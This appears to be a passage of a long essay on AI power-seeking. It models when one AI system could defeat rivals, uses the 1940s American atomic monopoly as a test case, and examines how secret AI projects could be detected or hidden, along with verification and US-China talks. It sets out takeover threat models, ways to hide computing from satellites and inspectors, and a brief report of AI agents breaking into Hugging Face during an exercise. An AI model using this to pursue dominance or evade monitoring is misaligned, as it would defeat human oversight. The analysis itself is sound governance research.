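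Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 20, and one system is 15 days behind the other. A system that knows it is ahead can beat a rival that defends, because its attack is ready on day 30 and the rival's defence is not ready until day 35. If it is behind, its attack is not ready until day 45, and the rival's defence is ready on day 20. A system that thinks it equally likely to be ahead or behind therefore has only an even chance of success, and by attacking it also risks being caught without a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend increasing this uncertainty and limiting what each system knows about its opponent's capabilities.

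But the recommendation depends on defences being quick enough. With an attack time of 10 days, a defence time of 30 and a lag of 5, even the leader couldn't finish a defence before the follower attacked. A side that expected an attack would do better to attack than to defend, whatever it believed about who was ahead. If defence takes longer than attack, as the two philosophers think likely, a defence protects only the leader, and only when the extra time it takes is less than the lag. Keeping both sides unsure who is ahead is then a much weaker safeguard.

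### Many rivals

To dominate, a leader has to beat every rival, so AT < LT + DT must hold for each of them. If the leader has five independent rivals and a 0.9 chance of beating each, its chance of beating them all is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. It would also have to divide its resources among five attacks. If this cut each chance to 0.8, the overall chance would fall to about 0.33. More rivals also mean more potential attackers, so each system has more reason to spend time on defence.

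This result depends on the rivals being independent. If all five ran on the same software, a single flaw might let the leader defeat them all at once, and the leader's chance of success would rise back to about 0.9. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think variety among AI systems makes a multipolar outcome more likely, though they add that variety could make it harder to align all the systems by the same method. They also worry that each new project makes it harder for humanity to agree not to build such systems at all.

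A leader that fails to beat every rival may still beat all but one. In the example with five rivals and a 0.9 chance against each, the leader falls short about 41 per cent of the time, and exactly one rival survives in most of those cases (about 33 per cent of the total). The model also allows the leader only one attempt. If it could attack any survivors again with the same odds, its chance of beating all five would rise to about 95 per cent. The real figure should be lower, because a rival that had survived one attack would presumably be better prepared for the next.

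### How much depends on the assumptions

Takeoff time cancels only if it is the same for both sides. If it differs, the leader wins when

AT < LT + DT + (follower's takeoff time − leader's takeoff time).

In the first example the leader won by five days. If its developers held it back for ten extra days of safety tests, it would lose its chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that the constraints needed to align a system might make it slightly less capable than an unaligned one. A follower that stole the leader's model could also shorten its own takeoff.

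The all-or-nothing attack is a bigger simplification. Economists who study conflict often make the chance of victory depend on how much each side commits to the fight. In one such formula, the leader's chance is its own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. A leader 1.3 times as capable as its follower would then win about 57 per cent of the time, and one eleven times as capable about 92 per cent. A four-month lag can produce either ratio, depending on how sharply progress accelerates, so the shape of takeoff does matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this, and also mention a formula based on the difference in strength instead of the ratio. If both sides keep doubling in strength every month, the leader's chance stays the same under the first formula but approaches certainty under the second. No one knows which formula would fit a fight between AI systems.

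The follower in the model also starts its defence as soon as it can, without waiting for a warning. A real government or company might not believe in the threat, or might spend the money on something else. Every day it hesitates adds a day to its defence time. But its engineers could also begin before takeoff, for example by using ordinary AI tools to find and repair flaws automatically. A head start of six days would have saved the follower in the first example.

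The model also assumes that the two sides cannot make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the leader would still gain by attacking after the follower had made concessions, so the follower has no reason to make any. Goldstein (2026) applies a bargaining model to conflict between AI and humans in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, and also considers such failures of trust likely. If trade were valuable enough for the leader to keep its word, several powers would be more likely to survive.

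The model fits states less well than it fits AI systems. It was written with computer networks in mind, where one successful attack might finish an opponent. A fight between AI and humanity, according to the paper, would look more like a conventional war. Some states also start with defences. If a country's nuclear forces can survive a first strike, its defence was complete before the leader's takeoff began, and the result stays the same however far the country lags, unless the leader finds a way to neutralise those forces.

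## A test case: the American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. It dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model's terms, the lag was 49 months, far longer than any AI developer's lead today. Yet the United States did not come to rule the world. It didn't even stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, so it failed Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage.

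According to American Foreign Relations' encyclopaedia article *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Harry Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, but the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin took the bombing of Japan as an anti-Soviet act that upset the postwar balance of power. Over the next four years Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and continued work on his own bomb. The monopoly may still have restrained him a little, because he seems to have taken more risks once it ended. In a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, Burr (2009) writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

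### Few bombs, and few ways to deliver them

Weeks after Hiroshima, American air force planners asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. They had to wait years for even the smaller number. The official count of the stockpile comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's table of historical statistics, *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers.

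| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

On either count, the United States had a few dozen bombs at most for the first half of the monopoly. Many were unassembled, and a trained team needed about two days to put each one together. The wartime teams had gone back to civilian life.

Delivery was just as difficult. At the start of 1948 the air force had 32 working bombers that could carry the main type of bomb, all in one group in New Mexico, and six crews qualified to fly atomic missions. Up to a fifth of the target cities were too far away for the crews to fly home. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a practice attack on an air base in Ohio. Two-thirds of the 303 simulated bombs missed by more than 7,000 feet, roughly the radius of destruction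 at Hiroshima.

The American stockpile grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year between 1947 and 1949, but it became large only after the monopoly ended. The United States had 841 bombs in 1952. Its stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021) by NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, as Burr notes, and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. So America's numerical advantage was larger in the early 1950s, when there were two nuclear powers, than at any time during its monopoly.

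### What the planners thought the bombs could do

A plan of July 1947 called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities. Its drafters expected to kill or injure about a million people and thought this might persuade Moscow to sue for peace. They assumed that they would have between 100 and 200 bombs. The real number was so secret that the planners did not know it, and Truman was shocked when he learned how small it was.

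By January 1949 the plan, now named Trojan, called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, had asked a committee of six officers what such an attack would achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They concluded that it would not make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control, and that it would make most of the population more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although shortages, above all of fuel, would gradually slow them.

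The Soviet Union had just won the war against Germany despite losing about ten times that many people. The committee's estimate was also optimistic about the attack. Harmon and colleagues assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. LeMay's crews had done far worse over Ohio, even without enemy fire.

The officers still considered the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to Soviet war-making capacity, and they recommended using it early if war came. They saw it as a way to help win a long war that armies would also have to fight.

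Those armies were mostly Soviet. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could mobilise as many as 245 divisions and send 120 of them into Western Europe, where the United States had one division left by mid-1947. Planners expected most of the continent to fall in about 45 days. Historians have since argued that many Soviet divisions were well under strength, but Truman's advisers had to rely on the estimates they had, which implied that the United States could attack and burn Soviet cities but would lose Western European capitals such as Paris and Rome.

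### The case for striking first

Some people nevertheless wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, became widespread in postwar military planning. He writes that leaders who favoured striking first were often cryptic about it because it offended a powerful American ideal.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the atomic weapons capacity of any country that was not a firm ally before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell reached a similar position because he hated war. He thought only a world authority could prevent an atomic war, and for a time he favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept such an authority. In 1948 he argued that the West could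 fight before the Russians had atomic bombs, fight afterwards, or submit.

The argument for preventive war depends on two predictions: that war with the Soviet Union was likely anyway, and that fighting early would be much less destructive than fighting late. The first was a guess, and it turned out to be wrong. The Harmon report gave good reason to doubt the second, since even a perfect atomic attack would have started a long war in Europe. NSC 68, a strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly on the grounds that atomic bombing alone was unlikely to make Moscow surrender. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

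It is hard to say how much of the restraint was moral. In May 1948 Truman asked for a war plan that did not use atomic bombs, in case an agreement outlawed them or the public refused to allow their use "for aggressive purposes". The defence secretary later told the Joint Chiefs to ignore the request. The public had also insisted on bringing the troops home, and Congress and the White House kept military budgets well below what the war plans required. But Truman could not have won a war quickly, so he was little tempted to start one. The early 1950s are a slightly better test, because the United States then had many more bombs than the Soviet Union. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war for the sake of peace in August 1950, the government disowned his remarks, though by then the Soviet Union might have been able to hit back.

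### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. The proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. An international organisation would control the raw materials for bombs and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no great power could veto.

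The two sides disagreed about whether international control or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before arrangements for control. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

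*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, on growing Cold War tension, concern for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

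That suspicion was reasonable even if the American offer was sincere. After giving up its bombs, the United States would still have known how to make them, whereas the Soviet Union would have given up the chance to learn. Inspectors would also have had to locate Soviet industrial sites, and American bomber crews badly needed that information. But if the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had to rely on Soviet promises alone, because it could see very little of what happened inside the Soviet Union.

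The later Non-Proliferation Treaty did win Soviet support. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, it became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A leading state may therefore have its best chance to propose a binding agreement when its rival is least willing to sign.

### Spies and filters

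Stalin had another reason to refuse, which was that he was already well on the way to a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist at Los Alamos, had passed bomb designs to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years.

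American intelligence knew much less about the Soviet project. In July 1948 the head of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, though mid-1950 was remotely possible. CIA agents had picked up useful clues, such as Soviet-occupied Germany's production of a form of calcium needed to make uranium metal, but the analysts who wrote the estimates failed to consider them. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, those analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

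Another part of the government, the air force, had already detected the Soviet test. In 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had made the air force responsible for detecting foreign atomic explosions, and by spring 1949 it was flying routine patrols with filters that trapped airborne particles. On 3 September a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactive traces on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111.

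Six days later Hillenkoetter told Truman of "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a document that Foreign Policy later featured. More flights followed, the British sampled the air north of Scotland, and the US Navy analysed rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Scientists concluded that someone had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), and said that his government had always expected other nations to catch up.

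The announcement also surprised Soviet leaders, who, according to History News Network, had no idea that the Americans could identify a distant atomic explosion. They had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own programme. The American programme did speed up, and Burr names the Soviet bomb as one stimulus for NSC 68, which called for massive military spending.

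The Americans could therefore detect a finished bomb within days, but they had expected it almost four years later than it came. The detection also depended partly on timing, because routine patrols had begun only a few months earlier. The bad forecast may have made the world safer for a while, because a government that expected its monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to hurry into a war in 1948.

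### How far the case carries over to AI

The leader in AI could have many copies of its invention much sooner than the United States had many atomic bombs. In 1947, two years after it learned to build them, the United States had 13. A company that trains a powerful model can run as many copies as its chips allow on the day training ends, though it would still need time to build factories or drones.

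A stolen AI model is also easier to put to use than a stolen bomb design. Fuchs could give Moscow a design, but Soviet engineers still had to obtain uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights and already has the chips to run it can skip the equivalent production work. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who find no direct nuclear parallel to this danger. She also reports Ord's conclusion that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, important ideas would leak and rival AI teams would stay close behind.

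Progress in AI is also harder to see. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive to build and difficult to hide, with weaponised AI, which may be neither. After Hiroshima everyone knew that the United States had the bomb, but an AI developer could hide its lead. A rival could also catch up in secret, without producing anything like the radioactive fallout that revealed the first Soviet test to the United States in 1949.

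Truman could use his atomic advantage only by killing people in cities or threatening to, so the moral restraint might be weaker if AI made conquest less bloody. The first user of advanced AI might also be a company, whereas the American government owned the bomb from the start.

Other parts of this history would probably repeat. A leader would still need to turn an invention into control over territory and people, against rivals with older kinds of strength, such as the Red Army in 1948 or nuclear arsenals now. Intelligence agencies would still misjudge how far behind a secretive rival was. The others would see any plan that let the leader keep its advantage until they had all submitted to inspection much as Stalin saw Baruch's plan.

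Zaidi and Dafoe warn that these lessons all come from a single case. The United States was a democracy that had just finished a war and wanted its soldiers home. Nazi Germany would probably have used an arsenal of 13 bombs, although it could hardly have conquered the world with them either.

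## What rivals can detect

If rivals notice early that a government or company is seeking power over all the others, they can copy its project, build defences, demand a bargain, ally with others who feel threatened, or attack. Once it has won, they can do none of these. Secrecy therefore works like a longer lag in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, because a follower that doesn't know it is under threat has no reason to start preparing a defence.

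### When a secret bid pays

Suppose a secret bid for dominance gains an actor G if nobody notices and costs it C if somebody does, both compared with not trying. If p is the chance of detection, the actor can expect (1 − p) × G − p × C. The bid pays only if

p < G / (G + C).

With G = 10 and C = 90, the threshold is 10 per cent, so a one-in-five chance of detection would deter the attempt. But the threshold rises with the prize. An actor that valued world domination at 900 would go ahead unless the chance of detection was above 91 per cent. The threshold also rises if the actor expects a rival to win in its place, because holding back then looks worse. Mistaken accusations raise it too. If rivals have a 5 per cent chance of punishing an innocent actor, that actor has less to lose by cheating, and the threshold in the first example goes from 10 to 14.5 per cent.

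The formula treats detection as a single event, but the risk accumulates over time. A project with a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month has about a 10 per cent chance after two months, 46 per cent after a year and 71 per cent after two years. Secrecy may therefore be worthwhile for a quick project but not for a slow one.

The model's most serious omission is that rivals may detect a bid too late to respond. Suppose they have a 40 per cent chance of detecting it, but only one discovery in five comes in time. If a late discovery does the actor no harm, only the 8 per cent chance of a timely one counts against the bid, and the bid in the first example is worth making after all. The American air force detected the first Soviet atomic bomb within days, but too late to prevent it. The model also assumes that rivals believe what they see and are willing to act on it.

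### Signs visible from outside

Large data centres are the easiest sign to spot, and they take long enough to build that rivals get some warning. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on chips. Epoch AI also uses land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

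A government could put the computers underground or disguise the building as a factory, and generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

A small number of sellers hold records of chip purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owner. Buyers can hide behind front companies or smugglers, or rent computing power in another country. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be, and Epoch AI had matched only about 15 per cent of the chips to particular sites.

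In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI researchers who stop publishing or leave for an unnamed employer might likewise lead rivals to suspect a secret project. But many companies already keep their research to themselves, so silence is weaker evidence than it was in 1942. A careful government could also hide a project by having its researchers keep publishing minor work.

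Intelligence agencies can intercept messages between researchers, suppliers and officials. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) described Chinese collection of data in transit around the world. Encryption protects the content of messages, but often doesn't hide who is talking to whom. For more protection, a project can disconnect its computers from outside networks, though this makes work less convenient.

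Insiders may know things that satellites cannot detect, and the risk of a leak depends heavily on how many insiders there are. If each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, a project with 1,000 insiders has a 63 per cent chance of a leak that year, and a project with 50 has a 5 per cent chance. A company that replaces most of its researchers with AI systems would also remove most of its potential leakers.

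Stealing the model itself gives a rival the best evidence, because the thief can run it and measure what it can do. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes the theft of intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. Better security would stop such thefts and also make rivals less sure of what the company has. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that a stand-off based on threats of sabotage largely requires security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let other governments look in. Deliberately keeping security at that level would be hard.

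Anyone can test a model once a company has released it, but this shows only the minimum the company is able to build. It may be capable of much more if it has kept its best system back.

### What leaves little trace

A better algorithm can be hard for rivals to detect because it requires no new construction. It may be a short piece of code known to a dozen people. If it cuts the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of ten, a site with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 100,000, and rivals who count only chips would see no change. They might learn of the improvement from a spy, or from a product that was suspiciously cheap to run.

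An existing data centre can also be used to serve customers one week and to train a new model or run thousands of automated researchers the next, and it would look the same from a satellite. The owner might have to raise prices or turn customers away, which would be a clue, but an ordinary chip shortage has the same effect. Rivals can therefore tell who could attempt to dominate much more easily than whether anyone has started.

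People who judge a company's progress by its products can't see the models it uses only internally. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* calls it plausible that companies will want secrecy if AI systems that automate research become extremely powerful within a few months. It also lists reasons secrecy might fail. Developers may need contact with customers to train powerful models, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the risk of a leak grows with the importance of the secret.

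Intentions are even harder to detect. China says it is concentrating on applying AI in industry rather than on building AI that matches humans at everything. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community wonder whether this is a trick to cover a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". The newspaper found that most insiders think China's stated policy is sincere. Leading Chinese companies do have far less money and computing power than American ones. But a rival that expects deception can take the lack of evidence for a secret programme as proof that it is well hidden.

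### Arnold's critique

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China are likely to misjudge each other. He is criticizing MAIM, a proposed form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, but his argument applies to any arrangement that relies on spying. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might overlook a new model design in China and lose without responding.

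Arnold's first reason is that governments watch chips, computing power and data centres but overlook algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, which also matter. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it performed well and had cost far less than American models. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 two months earlier, so officials could have anticipated it without spies, which weakens the example. But it does show that governments can miss even what a company publishes, so they may well miss what it hides.

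His second concern is speed. A breakthrough might come and go before an intelligence agency has understood it. Like a stolen model, a report on a fast-moving rival may be out of date by the time it is ready. Each side also knows the other may panic. If a government expects its rival to attack as soon as the rival suspects a breakthrough, it has a reason to attack first.

Arnold also argues that there are too many places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some at several sites, and others are in Europe. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American companies have lax security and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies, he says, are hard to infiltrate but publish many of their models. The number of laboratories may matter less than he suggests, because only a few have the chips to get far ahead of everyone else, and a spy agency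 can concentrate on those.

His last objection is to the spying itself. A spy who can tell how far a rival has got can usually steal the work too, so the rival has good reason to treat the two as the same offence. Governments may also spread false information about their progress. Even accurate information doesn't always calm rivals, because in some models of AI races developers take more risks once they know how close their competitors are.

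Arnold gives these as reasons for doubt but doesn't attach a probability to them. Barnett and Scher are more confident about the present. They think visibility is probably high as long as training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

### How large a project could stay hidden

Satellites reliably find big data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for them. It found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four that used less. With only four small sites in the sample, a program that normally finds half of such sites would still miss them all about 6 per cent of the time.

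A physical reason to expect the sharp drop is that data centres are recognisable in satellite images mostly by their cooling equipment. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size. The last two columns show how long a site would take to reach two proposed treaty limits on the number of operations in a training run, assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

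| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large plant, odd for the building's size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like that of a hotel or hospital | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 9 months | 790 years |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lower limit, which a site at the edge of what satellites can find would exceed in three days. Two other proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, set the higher limit. A secret project would need about 100,000 chips to reach it within a year.

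Power records are not enough to tell which small sites are innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If investigators checked 20,000 innocent sites and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of them, they would have 1,000 false leads.

All these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say they can't rule out a government hiding sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult. They use the number of chips that Epoch AI could not trace as a rough ceiling. Ordinary owners probably hold much of this stock, which leaves perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

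*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater is possible but very demanding, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Putting the computers underground or in a building that looks like an ordinary factory would be easier. A state could instead spread the work over many small sites. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, considers it "highly unlikely" that such an operation would stay secret. That assessment depends on the methods MIRI proposes, which assume an international agreement and wide cooperation.

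None of these studies gives an overall chance of detecting a project that a state has hidden well. Combining detection methods should help a great deal if they are independent. Five independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding a site, would together have an 83 per cent chance. But a good disguise may defeat several methods at once, since a fake aluminium plant would explain the building, the power use and the lorries.

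A well-hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have half the computing power of the Omaha site, so it would probably need much better algorithms to overtake a leader working in the open. A secret project would be more dangerous under an agreement to stop or slow down, because even a small one could keep advancing while everyone else held back.

### Checking by agreement

Verification means checking whether another party is doing what it declared or promised. For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that chips in known buildings aren't used to break the rules.

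New chips are the easiest to count. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered building. If that failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be good enough today, since nobody can yet build a secret factory for the best chips. Chips already sold are a bigger problem because a country could leave some out of its first declaration.

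*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how inspectors could look for undeclared computers, including any in hidden rooms at declared data centres. Cameras could then show whether anyone moves chips, and the sales records of companies that supply cooling and electrical equipment could reveal undeclared sites.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One method requires the owner to record every job. Inspectors pick some of the records at random, rerun those jobs on a machine they trust, and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the records were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, 60 checks would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time, and one is enough to expose the cheating. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* applies the same reasoning to network taps, devices that intercept the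 traffic to and from the chips, on the assumption that a state caught once has lost. However, the taps must cover almost all of the traffic.

A total for the whole data centre would be simpler to check but would reveal little about whether the owner is following the rules. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore calls for evidence on individual jobs. The available tools aren't ready for an opponent who is trying to cheat. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes for confirming that a data centre is only running finished models would probably be ineffective. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special monitoring hardware.

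Dangerous AI models are harder to identify than banned nuclear missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned by treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, but no similar instrument can tell a dangerous AI model from a harmless one. Counting chips is closer to nuclear inspection because chips are physical objects, but a treaty that counted only chips would miss better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes 28 ways of checking limits on research itself to help fill that gap, including some meant to uncover secret projects.

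### What openness costs

Inspectors also learn things unrelated to the treaty. A list of data centres shows a rival what to target, and a detailed record of a training run may reveal how to build the model. War on the Rocks considers a US-China agreement to declare large training runs in advance, and argues that each extra assurance may expose something of strategic value. If a state holds information back, its rival stays suspicious. Better AI for analysing the evidence would help inspectors catch more cheating, but also infer more secrets from what they are allowed to see. The Baruch Plan's inspections would have posed a similar problem for Stalin.

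The leader usually has more to lose because it has more secrets worth stealing. As one solution, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, checked by both sides, that would analyse confidential records without revealing them.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that, instead of waiting for that technology, the two governments give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies and accept that some secrets will leak. Audits could begin much sooner, and people who can question staff and read internal documents may notice things that a network tap would miss. But auditors inside known companies can't see a project elsewhere. The leader would also give away methods it might need if the agreement collapsed.

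### What the United States and China have arranged

Neither government has agreed to anything like this. Their first official talks on AI risk, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and wanted to discuss export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. That November, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed officials in both countries.

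At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Both governments promised a "next exchange" in or by November, perhaps because, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported, negotiators had already discussed AI shortly before the summit.

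On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue as under way. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported. A week later, it was still publicly unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

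The channel is meant for accidents. In July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick warning through the channel could prevent a dangerous response. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

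Such a channel can reduce false alarms, but it does little to expose a secret bid for dominance. Each government decides what to report, and neither gains the right to count the other's chips, enter its buildings or check its account. A state secretly training a powerful model would have no incident to report. It could even use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Verification is a long way off, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

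The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting has the same weakness. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the promise. A country that was attacked also could not tell whether a person had approved the operation.

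## Deterrence, sabotage and preventive attack

A government that detects a rival's bid for dominance has to decide whether to attack while it still can. War is wasteful, so two governments that understand their situation should normally prefer a bargain. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fight anyway.

Suppose two states share an income of 1 in each of ten equal periods, and the winner of a war would take everything. War costs each side 1. If the weaker side has a 40 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to it and 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the stronger side. War would destroy the remaining 2 of the total income of 10, so both sides do better under any peaceful deal that gives the weaker one between 3 and 5.

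The two sides may miss such a deal because each knows its own strength better than its opponent does and has reason to bluff. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it has grown stronger. Suppose both sides know that the weaker one's chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent after the first period. Fighting later would be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1, so the weaker side would then have to accept whatever the stronger side offered. The stronger side can hand over all of the first period's income, but it cannot commit to sharing later income. A peaceful deal can therefore guarantee the weaker side at most about 1, while fighting now is worth 3. The weaker side attacks, even though both sides would prefer an enforceable deal that gave it 4.

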